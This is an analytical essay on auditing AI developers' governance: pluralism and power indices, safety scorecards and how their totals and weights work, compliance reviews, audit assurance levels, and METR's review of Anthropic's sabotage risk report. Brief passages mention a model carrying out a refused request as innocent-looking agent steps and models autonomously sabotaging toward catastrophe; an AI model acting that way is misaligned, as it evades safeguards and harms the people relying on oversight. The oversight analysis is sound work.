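OpenAI's large apparent lead over Anthropic is less certain than the ranking suggests. If each company's coverage is about the same in every pillar, OpenAI's full range is roughly 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's is 0.06 to 0.78, so the two overlap almost completely. The measure is also hard to interpret because it puts UNICEF level with Meta. The most likely explanation is that most organisations publish very little of what the team was looking for.

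Mushkani acknowledges that a company could game the index by publishing documents that do not match its practice, and that the sources lean towards English. He recommends that buyers of AI systems use the figure that counts unknowns as zero. He also describes the early comparisons as a baseline, which is fair. The pilot gives some evidence that developers document little public influence over their decisions, but almost no evidence about which developer allows the most influence.

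### Two proposals without results

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose to measure power directly. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition: one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what it otherwise would not. Each relationship gets a profile instead of a single number. The profile records the resources behind the power, the means of using them, which behaviour the power can change and by how much, and what each side gives up to exert or resist influence.

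A developer can have power over a university laboratory that studies its models. The developer's resources include the models, and its means is to grant or refuse access to them. It can affect the laboratory's choice of research topics, and the degree of its power is how much it changes the probability that the laboratory drops a critical project. If the developer refuses access, the laboratory may lose two years' work while the developer loses almost nothing. An auditor who needs access is in much the same position as the laboratory.

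The index does not yet exist. To build it, Kim and colleagues would ask experts from industry, academia, government and civil society to answer questions in repeated rounds, with a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, until the answers settle. The experts would choose the actor groups, indicators and data sources. The current plan treats the technology sector as one group, which puts an engineer who raises a safety concern in the same group as the executive who overrules her. The final index could separate individual companies.

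In *The Last Vote* (2025), Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose an Incident Severity Score for harm that AI does to democracy. The simplest version rates an incident from 0 to 1 on its impact, the ease of exploiting it, the ease of repeating it and the number of people exposed. Each stakeholder group then decides how much the four factors matter, with weights that add up to one:

score = (weight × impact) + (weight × exploitability) + (weight × replicability) + (weight × exposure)

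In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives voters in one city the wrong polling day. The four ratings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Residents care most about impact and choose weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a score of 0.75. Industry representatives care most about how many people saw the error and choose 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, which give 0.43. Under the proposal, a committee could demand changes to an application that scores above 0.6, so it could do so here if the residents' weights were used, but not if the industry representatives' were.

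Seven groups take part: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academics. A formula sets each group's share of influence according to its expertise, how directly the harm affects it, and how well its view fits the evidence. Affected communities get the highest multiplier for direct impact, up to 2.0, compared with a lowest multiplier of 0.8. If the groups were otherwise equal and the other six all had the lowest multiplier, the communities would have about 36 per cent of the influence and each other group about 11 per cent. If disagreement persists after deliberation, the most protective assessment from the affected communities prevails.

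The arithmetic is precise, but it depends on disputed judgements about each group's expertise and who speaks for a community. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that their method for deciding who speaks for a community is unclear. Their more elaborate formula also uses coefficients learned from past incidents, and it is not obvious how the groups' shares enter into it. They plan to test the score on cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Even if the test succeeds, the score would not be an audit of a developer, because it rates incidents and applications.

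### What has been tried on real companies

| Instrument | What it judges | Who scores | Used on named developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Levels | Power handed over in one area, and the quality of the process | Whoever fills in the card | Brief illustrations for Anthropic and Meta |
| AI Pluralism Index | Affected people's documented influence on an organisation | A project team | Yes, in a pilot |
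| AI Power Disparity Index | Power of groups over one another | Experts from four groups | No, a proposal |
| Incident Severity Score | Incidents and applications | Committees of stakeholders | No, a proposal |

No developer appears to have undergone a full governance audit in which users, workers or other affected people gave the scores. The Pluralism Index comes closest, but only its subject comes from democratic assessment, and a team of coders assigns the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades named companies, but its reviewers judge safety practice.

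### Is a developer enough like a state?

Perhaps nobody has done such an audit because the analogy between a state and a company is poor. A state has citizens who cannot easily leave, have a right to control it, and have equal votes, and each of these features is doubtful for a company.

A state can usually say who its citizens are. The equivalent group is harder to identify for an AI developer, because it has customers in many countries and its models also affect people who have never used them, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds into a chatbot. Cohen and Suzor (2024) observe in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public of a general-purpose model keeps changing as new uses and effects appear. An electoral roll for a developer could therefore be out of date within months.

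It is best to define the public separately for each decision. Ovadya and colleagues begin every process with a question and a "constituent population", and organisers can select participants by lot from a population of any size. A rule about election advice in India would call for Indian voters, while the release of a model that could attack power stations concerns nearly everyone. States have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because their policies affect foreigners and residents who cannot vote. But whoever defines the population can influence the result, and Anthropic itself chose Americans. An audit would be more convincing if someone other than the audited company made that choice.

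People who dislike a chatbot can switch to another much more easily than they can emigrate. Ovadya and colleagues largely accept this and would leave most choices to individual users. They see a stronger case for democratic decisions when the effects fall on third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the stakes justify the effort of the process. A chatbot's tone meets none of these conditions, but the safety threshold for releasing a dangerous model meets all three, because a hospital that suffers a cyberattack gains nothing from having chosen a different supplier. The analogy between developers and governments therefore holds for only some of a developer's decisions, and an audit should concentrate on those.

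A rubric in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reserves its worst legitimacy grade for private actors that exercise "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. To give a company that grade, assessors must first show that its authority is like a government's, which the company would surely dispute.

Even where people cannot leave, that does not mean they should run the company. Shareholders own it, and elected governments can regulate it on the public's behalf. Ovadya and colleagues reply that profit serves the public only when companies bear the cost of the harm they do, which usually takes government action. Governments, however, are slow, know less than the developers and have no authority over foreign companies. The reply is reasonable, but they also tell companies that democratic processes would cost them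 much less than complying with regulation after the fact or being broken up by antitrust authorities. A company persuaded by that argument might well adopt such processes to keep regulators away.

There is a stronger answer to another objection, that the public does not understand the technology. Experts should estimate how likely a model is to help somebody make a biological weapon, but deciding how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research is not a technical question. Citizens' assemblies have dealt with problems of similar complexity after hearing from experts.

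Cohen and Suzor propose a different standard, contestability, meaning that people outside the company can challenge its decisions and the company has to respond. They doubt processes that the company runs, because it chooses the agenda and judges which recommendations are feasible. Majorities can also overlook a harm that falls mainly on a minority. Contestability requires that power is divided and that people can organise and get information from independent sources. Under this standard, an auditor would ask whether a patients' group could force a developer to reconsider a decision, and would care less about whether the public had made that decision.

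A supporter of popular control could reply that the right to object comes late, because objectors react to a plan somebody else has made and a released model may be impossible to recall. This is a good reason to give the public influence over release thresholds before anyone needs them. For most other decisions, contestability seems the better standard for a firm, since it doesn't require a worldwide electorate and lets managers run the company. The two standards also overlap, because a body with real power to make a company reconsider gives the public some control.

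**Equal votes.** Users, workers and non-users differ in what they know about a developer and how it affects them. Users know how its products behave. Workers know whether managers listen to safety concerns, but they may own shares or fear for their jobs. Non-users may be harmed without benefiting. Sahoo and Chhawacharia give affected communities more weight, but their seven groups don't include a separate one for a developer's own workers.

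Unequal weights seem to violate political equality. One could argue that equality means equal influence for people with equal stakes, and that a person whom an AI system wrongly accuses of fraud has more at stake than someone who uses it to write birthday poems. But weighting people by their stakes requires someone to measure those stakes, and every group would have reason to exaggerate its own. It would be simpler to give each person an equal say within a group and publish the groups' scores separately. If workers gave a company 2 out of 5 for its handling of safety concerns and users gave it 4, readers would learn more from seeing both scores than from an average of 3.

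Separate scores would also help readers see which group had the information needed to judge. A Kenyan who assesses Kenya's courts may have been in one, and can read about them in the newspapers. By contrast, few chatbot users know whether the developer's board saw the safety results before a launch. A panel of users could judge this only after the company had shown them the board's minutes.

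## Expert scorecards and how their totals are made

Raters who work mostly from published information need little or no consent from developers, so one scorecard can cover much of the industry, including companies that would never agree to an audit.

### Four scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors,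 then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and the other four companies failed. This domain is narrower than its name suggests, since three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best companies scored close to zero on how they would investigate a whistleblower's report. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

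The index instead puts the power to stop a release under safety frameworks. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker on frontier safety, and that xAI has defined neither a decision-maker nor a body to oversee one. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

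SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses much less evidence and many more criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read only the safety frameworks of 12 companies and scored each against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median across all 12 was 18. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from their rivals. Only Anthropic documents anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies score zero on involving internal auditors.

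SaferAI helped write the framework of one company it rated, G42, which came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores. Their results cover frameworks no more recent than late 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

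A third group of researchers measures transparency. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, from training data sources to economic effects. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney each got 14, and the average was just under 41. A company that openly described a poor safety process could still earn the points, so a high score doesn't show that a company is well run.

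The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team changed the indicators and set stricter standards for disclosures, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The same caution applies to Meta's fall from 60 to 31, reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

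The fourth scorecard, now historical, covers eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple 13 per cent and the average company 54 per cent. Apple had had only five months to show results, and the others more than a year.

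| Scorecard | What the scorers judge | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practice in six domains | 9 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |
| SaferAI ratings, December 2025 | Commitments in safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure about the main model | 13 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
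| White House commitments, end of 2024 | Public evidence of kept promises | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |

The scorecards apply very different standards. SaferAI gave Anthropic's safety framework 34 per cent, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave a later version a B−. SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so 34 per cent is far below what a nuclear regulator might expect but is still the highest score in the industry.

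### How scores become a total

SaferAI's scores from mid-2025, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, are a convenient example because one group of four criteria deals with how a company makes decisions about risk. The criteria ask whether the company has named an owner for each key risk, whether a management committee on risk meets regularly, whether there is a procedure for go/no-go decisions, and whether there is a procedure for escalating incidents. Each has a weight of 25 per cent. Anthropic scored 25, 0, 75 and 75, so its total was:

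(25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4 = 43.75

SaferAI reported this as 44 per cent. The table compares this method with two others that the raters could have used.

| Company | Risk owners | Risk committee | Go/no-go procedure | Escalation | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 43.75 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 75 | 0 | 10 | 75 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 10 | 25 | 75 | 10 | 30 | 21 | 10 |
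| OpenAI | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary average, a high score in one area fully offsets a low score in another, which statisticians call compensation. Anthropic gets 75 points for its go/no-go procedure, and these count as much as 75 points for a committee would. The geometric mean here is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a low score pulls the total down much further than in an ordinary average, and a single zero makes the total zero. Under a minimum rule, the total is the lowest score. Meta ranks third on the average. It ranks first on the other two measures because it is the only one of the five developers without a zero.

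Whether raters should average scores or use a minimum rule depends on whether one safeguard can substitute for another. A company might manage without a risk committee if a named executive applied a good go/no-go procedure, in which case an average is fair. But if nobody had the authority to block a release, even an excellent escalation procedure would only report problems to people who couldn't stop it. Raters should use a minimum rule for safeguards that others can't replace, or at least show any zeros next to the total.

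Geometric means have a practical drawback when the evidence consists of documents, because a company can raise its score sharply by adding one vague sentence, and most companies would do so. On SaferAI's scale, 0 means that the company doesn't mention something, and 10 means that it barely acknowledges it. If Anthropic had added one vague sentence about a risk committee and received 10 for it, its average would have risen from 43.75 to 46.25, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to 34.

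Stelling and colleagues sometimes let a strong practice make up for a weak one even more than an average would. Where two practices serve the same purpose, they count only the better one, so a company that doesn't test its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks if outsiders do.

The totals also combine scores in layers, which makes gaps harder to see. In the mid-2025 ratings, a risk committee counted for a quarter of the decision-making score, decision-making for a quarter of governance, and governance for a quarter of the overall score. A company that went from having no committee to having a perfect one would therefore have gained about 1.6 points out of 100.

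### Changing the weights

Anthropic's lead over xAI in decision-making depends on the equal weights. Someone who thinks accountability starts with a named person might give risk owners 40 per cent and each of the other criteria 20:

- Anthropic: (0.4 × 25) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 75) + (0.2 × 75) = 40
- xAI: (0.4 × 75) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.2 × 75) = 47

The order flips, and a smaller change would be enough. If the other three criteria split the remaining weight equally, xAI moves ahead once risk owners count for slightly more than 30 per cent. Nobody could show that 25 per cent is right and 31 per cent is wrong, so the scores give little reason to put either company first.

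Other comparisons depend less on the weights. Anthropic scored at least as high as OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all four criteria, so no choice of weights could put either of them ahead of it. Wan and colleagues find nearly the same pattern in transparency, where Anthropic discloses all but two of the things OpenAI does, as well as some that OpenAI doesn't. Raters could help readers by marking which places in a ranking hold under any reasonable weights and which depend on the weights chosen.

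In SaferAI's later ratings, Meta scores 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Each total gives equal weight to four parts. If risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards, counted for 40 per cent and the other parts for 20 each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6 to 21.0. Stelling and colleagues point out that other scorecards place Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and explain that those scorecards consider more evidence, such as published safety research. This is a good explanation, but Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings is so small that it hardly needs explaining.

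Raters who avoid choosing weights usually still count some topics more than others. The White House study has seven indicators on public reporting, three on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and two on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's score of 83.3 per cent is consistent with meeting 25 of 30 equally weighted indicators. If the indicators are equally weighted, public reporting counts for more than twice as much as protecting model weights, because the commitments happened to include more items on it.

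The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within each domain. An expert can give a serious failure the weight it deserves, even if it affects only one indicator. But a reader can't tell whether a B for governance reflects a good whistleblowing policy or a good legal structure, and two reviewers may have weighed them differently. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains equally, so the treatment of whistleblowers has the same weight as plans to prevent a human catastrophe.

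### Agreement between raters

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is not always sharp. A scorecard should therefore show how often its raters would agree if they scored separately.

The obvious figure is the percentage of scores on which they agree, but this can flatter a scorecard full of zeros. Suppose two raters each check 100 criteria, and each decides that a company meets 10 of them. They agree on 86, which sounds impressive. Two raters who each picked 10 criteria at random would agree on about 82, however, since both would answer "not met" to most of them. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

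(86 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.22

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low figure here is a reason for caution, because the raters agree on only three of the 17 criteria that at least one of them thought the company met. For scores with several levels, some versions of the measure treat 25 against 50 as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 90. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can also handle more than two raters and missing scores, which would suit a panel whose members each grade only some domains.

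The raters have to record their scores before they discuss them. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three parts of the frameworks and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed mistakes and made the scores more consistent between companies. But it can't show how closely two people would have agreed on their own, because only one person originally scored each part. If a second person scored even a tenth of the criteria without seeing the first scores, SaferAI could publish an agreement figure with modest extra work.

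The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. This may help them be frank about powerful companies, but it also hides any disagreement among them. A company averages 2.0 whether three reviewers all give it a C or give it an A, a C and an F. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers.

Some written comments suggest that the range of reviewers' scores would be worth seeing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little governance to evaluate, while others gave the companies some recognition for having no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Small disagreements can also matter near a grade boundary. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so a higher grade from one reviewer in one domain might have raised it to a C+.

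Reviewers who agree perfectly can still share a mistake, as V-Dem's coders can. The institute gives all its reviewers the same evidence sheets, so an important document missing from the sheets could mislead the whole panel. The scorecards are also not fully independent of one another. For its grades on safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although its own reviewers do the scoring. This overlap makes it less reassuring that Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second on both scorecards.

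### Good wording and good conduct

The main weakness of these scorecards, and of the AI Pluralism Index, is that they rely on public documents, which show what a company discloses and how it words its promises better than they show what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting errors can raise or lower a company's score.

Wording makes a large difference to SaferAI's scores. "We may consider" a safeguard scores lower than "we will", which is sensible because outsiders can't hold a company to the weaker statement. Stelling and colleagues attribute Google DeepMind's result partly to such tentative phrases. But a company could raise its score by changing a few verbs without changing its practices.

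The problem is clearest in the scores for security. Amazon got the highest score for its measures against model theft, 74 per cent, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI, which stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", got zero. These scores mainly show that Amazon described its security better, though its security may well be better too. In the White House study, companies averaged 17 per cent on the same subject, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had never promised to publish this evidence and might have security reasons not to. A zero in that study means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, though many readers will take it to mean that the company broke a promise.

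A clear document can also describe bad practices. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company has set a danger threshold, so a threshold too high to ever trigger a safeguard can still earn credit. A company can also score well for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including press investigations and tests of the models, but it still has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

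Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to describe publicly, so failing to describe one is itself a fault. This is convincing for most governance practices, because a company can say who can block a release or how often its risk committee meets without helping a thief. It is less convincing for security, where the fairest entry would often be "unknown".

### Scoring a company that refuses to take part

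Scorecards have an advantage over assessments that need a company's invitation, because the company can't block them by refusing access. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but the reviewers still graded them.

Mistral's only remedy was to complain, and it told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing AI models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is reasonable for some safeguards, because Mistral lets people download and modify its models, and a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that runs on someone else's computer. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, since a company with open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

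Companies can still influence their scores, because they decide how much evidence to supply. The survey gave the institute details of whistleblowing policies that weren't public, and taking part in it is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies in the Transparency Index that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those for which Wan and colleagues had to gather the information. Some of that difference surely reflects greater openness, but some reflects the hours staff spent finding and writing up the answers. A company that refuses to help will still be scored, though the score may be less informative.

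Scorecards can also put pressure on companies to disclose more. In 2024, when the Transparency Index team first asked companies to submit reports, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. It is hard to know how much of this they would have published anyway. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 points in 2025, which suggests that some companies are willing to accept a low score.

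Outsiders are best at catching broken promises to publish. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, and anyone could see that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. But if a company promised to test a model before its own engineers used it and then skipped the test, someone would need access to the company's internal records to find out.

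## Audits of whether a developer follows its safety framework

In a compliance review, a third party gets some internal access to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review could run. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two companies, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission reviews. Reviews are voluntary, so the company decides whether to have one, hires the reviewer and chooses what to show them.

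### Benefits and risks

People tend to work more carefully when they expect someone to check, and employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review also informs the company's board, which may not know how staff apply the framework from day to day. OpenAI and Meta judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so evidence from audits that rivals are following their own rules could reduce the pressure to rush. Most of the research behind these claims concerns audits in other fields, and AI developers may respond differently.

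Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a misconfigured system during a compliance review and later used the flaw to access Capital One's banking data. A reviewer at an AI developer might learn just as much about its security. The developer can reduce this risk by logging every file the reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Reviews also take money and managers' time, and some of this burden is the same for a small company as for a large one.

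Reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion, especially if they want to keep a large client. Employees may withhold information because they fear their managers or because everyone's pay depends on the launch. Lawyers have a further reason to withhold it, since evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Anonymous interviews would reassure employees who fear their managers but would do little to reduce the legal risk.

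Vague wording is the hardest problem to fix. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company would comply with this whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies state the conditions under which they must consult someone, and that reviewers list every promise too vague to check, though only the company can rewrite those promises.

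### Six choices in designing a review

The first decision is who should conduct the review. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the opposite strengths and had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Law firms are good at interviewing staff. Legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which may make employees more candid but doesn't help the public. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluation organisation. One member of the group works at METR, which could get some of that work.

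The reviewer's evidence comes in four tiers. Take the earlier claim that a developer did not release a model until it had passed its safety checks:

- *Structural* sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements, show who was supposed to approve the release.
- *Procedural* sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether that person did approve it.
- *Operational* sources, such as staff interviews and observed meetings, might reveal that the approval was a formality.
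- *Technical* sources, such as test results and system logs, show whether the model passed and when.

The reviewer also needs to turn promises into something measurable. Grading each promise as written is cheap and easy to understand but leaves a lot to interpretation. Breaking the promise into a set of controls is more precise. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, to remain accurate after release. It could have five controls: two named people who monitor the case, an escalation procedure for the engineer on call, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. The sample size matters because a reviewer who tests two of the five has only a 40 per cent chance of catching a single neglected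 control.

A third method grades how mature each process is, from improvised to continually improving. It suits a company that wants to improve, but Homewood and colleagues think it does more than a compliance review needs, which is a single passing level. Under either of the more detailed methods, the company or a firm it hires sets the criteria before the review, so the company could easily choose controls that it already meets.

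A company can also choose whether to keep the review secret, announce that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It can proceed with its plans regardless of the findings or delay some of them until it complies. It can hold reviews whenever it likes, on fixed dates, or before events such as a release. If the company picks the date, it can wait until its record looks good. Fixed dates prevent this but encourage staff to behave well only around review time. Holding a review before each release would at least encourage good behavior when a release is approaching, but the company will probably resist anything that could delay a launch.

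Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three versions:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
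| Disclosure | A public statement that a review took place | Overall result for the public, summary for key stakeholders | Summary for the public, detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Response to failures | No delay | Some plans wait until the company meets its promises in a few key areas | Some plans wait until it does so in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

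The choices in designing an audit depend on one another. For example, an audit that only examines organisation charts gains little from hiring AI experts, and an audit against a detailed set of controls needs more evidence than charts and meeting minutes.

The minimalist version could help a company find its mistakes, but outsiders would gain almost nothing. A company could fail the review, release its next model on schedule and truthfully announce that a third party had reviewed its compliance. Only the more ambitious version and the comprehensive one make the result public. Even the comprehensive version lets a company go ahead while breaking promises outside the key areas. Homewood and colleagues also allow the company to act only on the findings it agrees with, which would let it overrule the reviewer.

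### The industry's narrower account

Developers describe a smaller role for third parties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers practice among the industry body's members and identifies three functions for third parties.

In *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or conduct what the Forum calls a holistic review, which follows the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. In *robustness*, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Supplementation would often count as first-party work under ISO/IEC's definitions, because the experts are helping the developer assess itself.

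Confirmation can catch errors that an accountant would miss. An outsider who reruns a test may find that slightly rewording a question changes the score greatly, or that the test of biological knowledge covers only ordinary microbiology. But the Frontier Model Forum leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance. Its three functions concern the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning behind a decision. An assessor could perform all three without learning that the executive who approved a release had no authority to approve it.

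The Forum also says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This limit makes sense for model weights, which someone could steal and use, but less sense for test records, because an assessor who receives only the results the company thinks relevant can't find the ones it left out.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, in which an accurate finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the rest:

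- *Portfolio blindness.* The auditor examines the public chatbot, while engineers use an internal model that has more permissions and weaker safeguards.
- *Configuration drift.* The model stays the same, but after the audit the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.
- *Safe parts in an unsafe whole.* A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but carries it out as a series of innocent-looking steps when it runs as an agent. The error can also go the other way, since strong controls may keep a worrying model safe.
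- *Mismatched boundaries.* The company protects its public service well but stores its model weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the service's safeguards.

Auditors should combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. A large amount of computing power that the company can't account for may point to an undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a reassuring test report deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the model's launch.

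The argument for judging the whole company is strong, but nobody has yet worked out how to do it reliably. Brundage and colleagues call for research on a standard way to combine the evidence into one assessment of a company's risk. Without one, two competent auditors could reach different overall conclusions from the same evidence. For now, a narrow audit that clearly states what it leaves out may be more useful than a vague judgement of the whole company.

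### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
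| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
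| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-tested cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose, with "very high uncertainty". In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if developers and others invested enough. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

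AAL-2 is the first level that can properly test the claim about safety checks. At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's account of how it works and can report only that nothing in the documents contradicts the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the decision records and interviews staff, and so could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for that model. The comprehensive compliance review would produce similar evidence. The minimalist review gives the reviewer no special access to models, which is less access than AAL-1 provides.

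Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A reader who thinks a developer is merely disorganised could learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, but one who thinks its executives are lying would need at least AAL-3.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented work so far comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

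In its risk reports, Anthropic makes its own case for how dangerous its models are. In the 2025 pilot report, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without the passages it planned to redact, so METR could judge the full argument and see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

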